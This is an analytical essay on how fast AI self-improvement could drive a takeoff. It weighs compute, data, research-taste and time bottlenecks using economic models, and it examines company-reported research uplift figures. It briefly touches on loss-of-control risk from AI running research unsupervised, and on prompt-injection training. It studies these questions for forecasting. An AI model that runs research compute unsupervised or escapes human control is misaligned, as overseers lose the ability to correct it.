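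Christiano's main argument for gradual change was that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is nearly as useful. The economy should therefore speed up before the most powerful systems exist. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff could finish sooner than an abrupt one, because useful early systems would speed up the work on later ones.

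In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky rejected the inference that a slightly worse system is nearly as useful. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make every AI system useful. Yudkowsky also expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world output growing at its usual rate of about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore the rules ended the world.

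Events since then partly support each of them. AI systems that fall well short of replacing researchers have proved very useful and lucrative, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

Christiano had also argued that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a nuclear chain reaction, where the multiplication factor is the size of each generation of neutrons relative to the last. After 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 has almost died out, while one with a factor of 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold. But the difference takes many generations to show. If each round of AI improvement took a month, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years. The analogy therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if the rounds become much shorter than they are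 today, or if the factor rises far above 1 within a few rounds.

AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC. One of them seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture. So growth may have sped up more abruptly in the past than it would in Christiano's slow takeoff, although the estimates for that period are sparse and each doubling still took at least a thousand years.

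World output can also be a poor guide to how smoothly AI is improving. The forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually while its part of the economy is still too small to noticeably affect total output. Suppose AI's part of the economy triples every year and the rest grows by 3%. World output then more than doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI's part quadruples every year instead, world output grows by only about two-thirds in those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI's part grows at a steady exponential rate in both cases.

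Davidson has forecast a takeoff that would be gradual but very fast. According to the Astral Codex Ten review *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year. The review compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

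## Which bottlenecks could hold self-improvement back, and how firmly?

For a takeoff as fast as Davidson's, capable AI researchers would also need computing power for experiments, data to learn from and time for training runs to finish. People might still have to decide which research to pursue. Any of these could become a bottleneck. Most of the work so far is about experiment compute, for which economists already had a suitable formula.

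### When more researchers stop helping

Economists use the formula to describe how labour and machinery combine in production:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, meaning how fast software improves, L is cognitive labour from people or AI, and K is experiment compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of labour, and ρ (rho) sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At ρ = 1, either can fully replace the other. As ρ falls towards 0, replacement gets harder, but more labour always raises output. At the limit of 0, with equal weights and compute fixed, each doubling of labour raises output by 41%.

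If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so output approaches a ceiling of (1−a)^(1/ρ) × K. Suppose labour, compute and output all start at 1 and the weights are equal. Unlimited AI labour then raises output at most 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times, if ρ is −0.4, and at most 0.5^(−5), or 32 times, if ρ is −0.2.

The table shows how many times output rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1/(1−ρ).

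| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Small differences in ρ can therefore decide the question. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, fitting three years of progress into one year required an initial speed-up of about sixfold. That speed-up is just out of reach if ρ is −0.4, but a hundredfold increase in labour would achieve it if ρ is −0.2. Such values are almost impossible to tell apart in ordinary data, because doubling the labour raises output by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if it is 0.

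The ceilings also depend on compute's weight in the formula. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute takes about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. If the company spends efficiently, compute's weight should be about the same, which lowers the ceilings from 5.7 to 2.8 and from 32 to 7.6.

Removing the ceiling would not guarantee acceleration either. At ρ = 0, extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with a weight of one-third, the returns ratio would have to exceed 3 rather than 1. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of that ratio by one-third reduces them from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, below the original threshold of 1.

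A hard ceiling would make full automation a one-off gain. Research would speed up until more AI labour made no difference. After that, research effort would grow only as fast as compute. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of A would settle at λc/β, the same formula as for human researchers but with compute growth in place of staff growth. The self-improvement loop would no longer add to that rate.

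### Evidence from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies' ratio of compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% change in relative prices shifts that ratio by more than 1%, σ is above 1 and compute and staff are substitutes.

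When K is the amount of research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58. That is far above the threshold, even with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. In their other version, K is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

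Both results come from the same fact: the companies spent a falling share of their research budgets on wages and a growing share on computing. Calculations got much cheaper relative to wages over the period, so the companies must have bought a great deal more of them, presumably in place of labor. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. Since the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments even as they got more expensive, they seem unable to do without them.

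The gap between the two estimates remained in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they got 2.30 and −0.01. The exception was a check that calculated compute prices differently, which lowered the first estimate to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold, if only by about one standard error.

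The weakest data are those on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The estimate that final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year suggests a very different ratio, although the two may define training differently. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both of their estimates could be wrong. The one for large experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of such experiments never changes.

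Taken literally, the second version means that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. If the number of those experiments also stayed the same, then research effort was flat for a decade while algorithmic efficiency grew exponentially. That would mean ideas were not getting harder to find, so the same number of experiments could sustain the same exponential growth indefinitely, and AI researchers would make no difference to it. It is more likely that larger training runs kept making new improvements possible, or that researchers can make some progress without more large experiments.

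Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result. That is a reason to doubt the estimate of 2.58, but it does little to confirm the other. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories run an experiment in which teams randomly receive different amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

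### Epoch AI's case and Davidson's replies

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the debate relied on evidence from factories. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a compute bottleneck in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that if research needed only researchers, an explosion driven by software alone might be about as likely as not. But they think research also needs data from experiments. They had no good estimate of ρ for AI, so they cited a study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval that put σ at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. With a value like that, they expect a software-driven acceleration to fade before efficiency has improved tenfold.

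They also point out that, among the fields of software they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress in software, each around three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests this may be because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. The pattern could also arise simply because a field that attracts money will buy more computers and hire more people at the same time.

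The computer chess estimate in that work measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran on changes to the Stockfish chess program, rather than by the number of people. The returns ratio was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. So even if each doubling of efficiency let developers run twice as many tests on the same computers, progress would probably slow a little. Chess programs are very different from language models, but this was the best data Epoch AI had for any field.

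Erdil and Barnett conclude that a software-only explosion should be considered unlikely by default, though they call their evidence low-quality and do not rule out that AI research is unusual.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argued in reply that the manufacturing figures should carry little weight. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, which is already above the ceiling for ρ = −0.4.

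Davidson also replies that estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero. Charles Jones has suggested this is because people eventually invent ways of working that make better use of whatever has become plentiful. A factory might take decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks. This may be too optimistic, because the AIs would have to find out which new methods work, and that could take experiments too.

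Davidson puts more weight on how much abundant labour could achieve with the computers companies already have, for example by running smaller experiments and improving software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He therefore finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress less than tenfold, which rules out a ρ below about −0.3. He also doubts that the maximum speed-up is below thirtyfold. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion but might well stop the later ones.

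This reasoning infers ρ from a guess about the ceiling, so it is only as reliable as that guess. The guess is based on conversations with AI researchers and lists of possible savings, not on measurement. Davidson grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Still, the manufacturing estimate is not a measurement of AI research either, and his objections to extrapolating it so far are strong.

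Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, and called his numbers very tentative. He defined such an explosion as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without any new hardware. That is about five years of progress by the conversion Davidson and Houlden used later. A year with three years' worth of progress would not count, so the estimate doesn't measure how likely compute is to be a bottleneck. If software has supplied half of past progress, it would have to improve about ten times as fast as usual to meet the definition. With equal weights on labour and compute, that is impossible if ρ is −0.4, and takes about a thousand times as much labour if ρ is −0.2.

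### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Davidson's most important technical point is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. Doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles both the number of experiments (on models of a given ability) and the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. The two inputs then grow together, so neither holds the other back, however negative ρ is. Whether progress accelerates depends only on whether the returns ratio is above 1, as it did before the argument included compute.

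This fails if useful experiments have to be almost as large as the biggest training runs. A company that doubles its efficiency will normally use the gain to train a more capable model on the same computers. Experiments at, say, a hundredth of that model's size will then take as much compute as before, so the company can run no more of them. It could avoid this limit for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability while steadily reducing the compute needed to train them, and only later using the freed compute to train a more capable model.

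Davidson objects that if this version of the bottleneck held, progress in algorithms should already have slowed down, and it has not. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run has fallen over the past ten years. The objection is strong against a strict bottleneck but weaker against a partial one, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for some of the lost experiments.

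AI might get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, but small experiments can mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others that found algorithmic progress in the main stage of training was about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. Anyone who tested new methods only on small models would have seen fewer than half as many doublings as occurred at the largest scale.

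If better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, a shortage of training compute could also stop progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, where capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithmic quality. With training compute at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation of Gundlach's finding. While compute was growing quickly, people had little reason to look for algorithms that did well without more of it. AI researchers limited to a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look, though nobody knows what they would find.

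Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by checking how well improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones, but only a few companies could afford the largest tests.

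### Learning from the real world

A shortage of training data could also slow self-improvement. According to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have partly worked around this in mathematics and programming by having models attempt problems, checking the attempts with a program, and training the models on the ones that succeed. Checking an answer is much harder in fields like biology, where it may take a slow and expensive experiment.

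Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, expects a shortage of data to slow even AI research, which looks like one of the easier cases because an AI can change some code, run it and see whether a model has improved. In an interview for Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argued that research depends on skills that people learn on the job, such as designing experiments or running an enormous computing cluster. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. He imagined every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he thought, collecting enough recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He thought such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

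Companies that make training data face a similar problem. Peter McIntyre's firm, Trajectory Labs, builds environments where AI models learn by trial and error. Some teach models to resist prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Designing these environments takes people who are very good at such attacks, and McIntyre told Transformer that the number available to hire is limited.

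Davidson answers that AI might learn to learn as efficiently as people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with vastly less data than the self-driving car company Waymo needed, though the teenager has already spent sixteen years or so learning how objects and people move. If automated researchers found a method that efficient, a little real-world data might be enough for each new skill. Companies are also paying outside suppliers billions of dollars a year for the data they lack. But Davidson's argument relies on automated researchers making a fundamental discovery, and Reed expects them to be worst at that kind of work.

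Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of the progress credited to better algorithms is really progress in data. Some of these improvements, such as filtering out bad text, can happen only once. If Millidge is right, AI researchers could not continue the past trend just by thinking harder. Others argue that most new algorithms make better use of the available data, so a shortage would matter less.

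A data shortage seems more likely to delay self-improvement than to stop it. The people Transformer interviewed disagree mostly about whether the necessary advances would take months or five to twenty years. A shortage could also leave AI far better at improving algorithms than at work where mistakes have serious consequences. AI mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took decades to develop because nobody could let them crash millions of times.

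### Research taste and waiting

Some parts of research may take longer to automate than others. The most common suggestion is research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, even a small share of remaining human work limits how much research can speed up. If people still do a tenth of the work and AI does everything else instantly, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the overall gain is only about fivefold.

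This ceiling rises as people's share of the work shrinks, from a hundredfold at 1% to a thousandfold at 0.1%. In Tadepalli's model, better AI steadily reduces the share of tasks that only people can do, so the bottleneck keeps moving. Chan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can produce explosive growth despite hard-to-automate tasks. They admit there are no data on which tasks will prove hardest. Taste may not be one of them, since AI systems are already better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas will work.

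If AI improves some parts of AI development much more than others, it could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if the process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model. AI progress could then accelerate sharply for a year or two and stall once the easy parts were done, with the bottlenecks unchanged throughout.

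Some waiting is unavoidable however good the researchers are. A project that needs ten week-long experiments, each depending on the last, takes ten weeks. AIs could guess the results and start several possible next steps at once, but that would use more compute. Jones's equation leaves out this delay, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Philip Trammell that limits how much a sudden influx of researchers can achieve at any given level of software, but it is harder to estimate from data.

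Training runs are the clearest example of a slow step. A minimum training time would not limit how much AI improved in each round. Time is therefore a weaker limit on total progress than a compute ceiling with a strongly negative ρ, but a firmer limit on progress within days or weeks.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert brings several of these limits together. He agrees that AI models are becoming central to their own development but argues that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. He says a takeoff requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost. He expects friction to break all of these assumptions. The more computing power and AI agents a company applies to a problem, the more the agents repeat themselves and the more of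 their effort is wasted.

Lambert argues in part that AI can automate only narrow kinds of research. An agent can already adjust a small model's training to lower its test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. But a lower loss does not always make a model more useful. Building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging any of them. Lambert thinks that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He remembers similar excitement between 2017 and 2022 about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs, but it never changed how he did his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace the best researchers soon.

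Lambert also expects sharply diminishing returns from running many agents in parallel. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Having AI manage the agents would not fully solve this, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. He thinks the intuition of the few best researchers and the time experiments take will ultimately determine the pace of progress.

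The other friction he describes is organisational. Companies have to raise money, turn computing power into revenue and choose between competing projects, and people will keep making those decisions. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly. But he also thinks it makes a loss of control less likely, because companies are unlikely to let AI run billions of dollars' worth of research computers unsupervised.

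All of this reflects what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert expects large gains from automating engineering and then basic model research, but he sees no equally simple step after that. AI might be excellent at improving existing methods without discovering the next fundamental one. He compares recent progress to a series of S-shaped curves, each looking exponential at the start. He expects the overall trend to seem "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

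Lambert does not name a unit, and as with Chollet's claim about science, much depends on which one he means. A straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index would match the steady progress of recent years. If he means that effective compute will rise by a constant amount each year, he is predicting a severe slowdown, which would fit badly with the "year (or more) of rapid progress" he also expects.

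Models of a takeoff already include most of Lambert's frictions. In Jones's equation, β measures the complexity brake and λ measures the wasted effort of parallel agents. Estimates of their ratio for AI research lie on both sides of the threshold, and Lambert offers no new ones. Allen's evidence for the brake was that patents per person peaked in the second half of the nineteenth century and then declined. American income per person kept growing exponentially through most of that decline, so a complexity brake of this kind is compatible with steady exponential growth.

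The limit on parallel agents is also weaker if AI researchers think faster as well as grow in number, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Automation can matter even if AI does not invent the next fundamental method. If AI took over only the engineering, human researchers could test their ideas sooner and might reach that method years earlier. By Amdahl's law, how much earlier depends on how much engineering was slowing them down.

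One reader replied to Lambert that better models would create better synthetic data, with an almost endless supply in mathematics and then in programming. This is a good answer for skills that a computer can check, but it does little to address Lambert's worry about combining many improvements into one useful model, which is judged by whether people find it better.

Lambert's strongest point is probably that doing well on a single measurable target is different from doing the whole job of a leading researcher. As long as AI can't do the whole job, people remain in the loop and AI works like a very good tool. But this argument depends on what AI cannot yet do, so each new model could weaken it, and METR has found no clear near-term bottleneck at Anthropic. Lambert expects lossy self-improvement to last only "a few years", and he accepts that AI able to replace most remote workers could arrive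 during that time.

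## How strong is the feedback from AI to AI research today?

As long as people stay in the loop, the strength of the feedback depends on how much AI helps them. Estimates from late 2026 seem to conflict. One is that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Another is that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The two are closer than they seem, because AI can help researchers enormously while the loop still depends on growing outside inputs. Much of the evidence comes from figures that AI companies publish about themselves.

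### What the companies report

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, such as writing and running code. Until June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (eWeek) explains that the figure means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, counting agents that run side by side and any helpers they launch. Because the figure measures running time and not output, an agent that spends six hours on a job adds more to the total than one that finishes the same job in ten minutes.

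The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Each experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's compute had also grown. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how much AI helps. But agents did very little high-level planning, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time.

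Anthropic's figures are similar. *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

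Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how writing eight times as much code would affect research output. If each line is worth as much as before, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if coding and other work count equally in the formula with ρ = 0, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption that each line is worth as much as before is a clear weak point, because an AI can easily write more code than a job needs.

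Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement. Its staff found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how things turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestion was judged better only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be good at catching mistakes without yet being able to lead the research.

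Companies also choose how to describe their own progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of that document, Anthropic said it was plausible that the factor was above 2.

### How far to trust researchers' own estimates

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' useful work. The most direct way to measure it is to ask the researchers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

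METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more widely, asking how much AI raised the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, which METR suspects is because they know of earlier research in which developers overestimated how much AI helped them. An early look at what respondents had produced also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

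METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that outsiders conduct the surveys and question people who understand exactly how the kinds of uplift differ.

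Those differences are large. If coding takes up half of a researcher's day and AI makes it ten times as fast, the day's work as a whole gets done only 1.8 times as fast. The researcher might still report producing four times as much, if AI also makes charts, tools and side projects that nobody would have bothered with before. The company's overall progress speeds up even less, because experiments still take time to run. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models gave a total speed-up of about 15–20%. Around then, the median estimate by the company's staff of their own uplift was 2x.

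The surveys are better evidence for the direction of change than for its size. Comparing two surveys shows correctly how much uplift has grown only if people overstated it by the same factor in both. That factor may have changed as people learned to use AI differently or came to expect more from it.

### Measuring the whole loop

Whether AI can sustain its own acceleration also depends on how much algorithmic progress the extra research brings and how much that progress improves AI. In their model, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of these steps along the loop and add the direct effect of past algorithmic progress. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the total exceeds 1.

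The direct effect is hard to measure separately, so Cunningham and colleagues subtract it from both sides of the condition and divide by what remains on the right. With the earlier invented figures of 0.4 for the effect through AI and 0.3 for the direct effect, this gives 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, which is still below 1. The result is a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

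This product is the strength of the loop. The return to research is the returns ratio λ/β, where research effort now includes people, AI and experiment compute. When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes the ratio 1.

They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, or about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If efficiency helps as much as compute, gaining one point takes about 15% (1/6.5) more efficiency. With a return to research of 1, keeping up the same pace after that gain takes 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least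 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, the team starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. They put its uplift at roughly 1, because studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from 1 to the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported, research effort grew by ln(4)/16, or about 9%, for each point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half the threshold. Uplift would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

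### How fragile the calibration is

Both percentages could easily be wrong. The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the paper lists several estimates of that rate. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, assuming research effort triples every year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
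| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a more recent estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the bottom row, the estimated gain of 9% is above the threshold and progress is already self-sustaining. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but nobody outside the companies knows how large that share was at the start.

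The 9% figure is probably too high as an average. It treats a fourfold gain in researchers' output as a fourfold gain in research effort, but effort also includes experiment compute. If labour counts for half, four times the labour doubles the effort, and the gain falls to about 4% per point. The calculation also combines an uplift that staff reported for Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8. And because its starting point does not come from a survey, any exaggeration in the fourfold estimate inflates the result in full. METR's survey of technical workers is more consistent, since the same people answered the same question about both years. A rise from 1.3 to 2 over 16 points would be a gain of less than 3% per point.

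However, an average can hide a recent increase. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made no difference to research and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain. The average would still be 9%, but the latest points would each have added 17%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So even if the estimate is right about the past two years, it gives little assurance about the next few models. Whitfill and Cunningham call it "very loose" and a first draft.

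The calibration also leaves out the slower economic loop through revenue and compute. Suppose models improve by 16 ECI points a year, this improvement causes all of the AI companies' threefold annual revenue growth, and training budgets grow in proportion to revenue. That loop would add about 0.45, bringing the total to roughly 1. These assumptions are generous because revenue also grows as more people discover existing models.

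### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single score for AI capability can also mislead because AI can get better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other tasks. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only these narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, not the broad capabilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy.

Whether broad capabilities would accelerate too depends on how much they continue to benefit from better algorithms. Suppose the total feedback on algorithmic efficiency is 1.2, so that efficiency accelerates. If each 1% gain in efficiency also makes further gains 0.3% less useful for broad capabilities, the corresponding figure for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, and their growth slows while efficiency growth speeds up. This could happen if a shortage of data held back only the broad capabilities.

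AI progress on narrow tasks can be fast. Anthropic gave each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asked it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Gains in the wider economy have been much smaller. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years.

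Slow adoption explains some of that difference, so broad capabilities may not lag by as much. A narrow acceleration could also spread, for example if it produced the data-efficient learning method that Davidson thinks is possible.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, expects AI to keep improving very quickly by ordinary standards and says he could be wrong.

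Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which his claim puts the loop's strength between 0.1 and 0.2, a fifth to a third of what the self-reported uplift implies. Another method in their paper can produce almost exactly this range from how much companies spend on AI, rather than from how much researchers say it helps them. If a company spends its research budget efficiently and uses a tenth of it to run AI, 1% more AI labour should raise research effort by 0.1%.

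The method also requires converting better AI into an equivalent amount of extra AI. The paper's estimates imply that one ECI point has the same effect as 15–30% more AI labour. With a tenth of the budget spent on AI, each point raises research effort by 1.5–3%. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.10 to 0.20, so the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to reach 1.

The budget share is the weakest part of this calculation, because companies do not publish it. OpenAI's figures suggest that a tenth is at least possible. At $600 a day, the median researcher's agents would cost about $150,000 over 250 working days, which is probably much less than a leading company pays the researcher. But the heaviest users spend over ten times as much, which raises the average. If the share were a third, the loop's strength would be between 0.3 and 0.65. The method also assumes that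 spending has caught up with what AI can do, which is doubtful because agents' running time overtook human working hours only in June.

Naam also argues that companies may need better AI just to maintain the present pace. This follows from Jones's equation. With a return to research of 1, algorithmic efficiency can keep tripling every year only if research effort triples too. If experiment compute triples but the number of researchers only doubles, uplift from AI has to grow by half each year to make up the difference. After three years, each researcher would be doing more than three times as much work, but progress would be no faster.

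The replies to Naam mostly address his wider argument rather than the figure of five to ten. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises several of them. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is near, because each step in AI progress has cost more than the last. But they find that progress has sped up, whereas Naam saw no sign of this in September.

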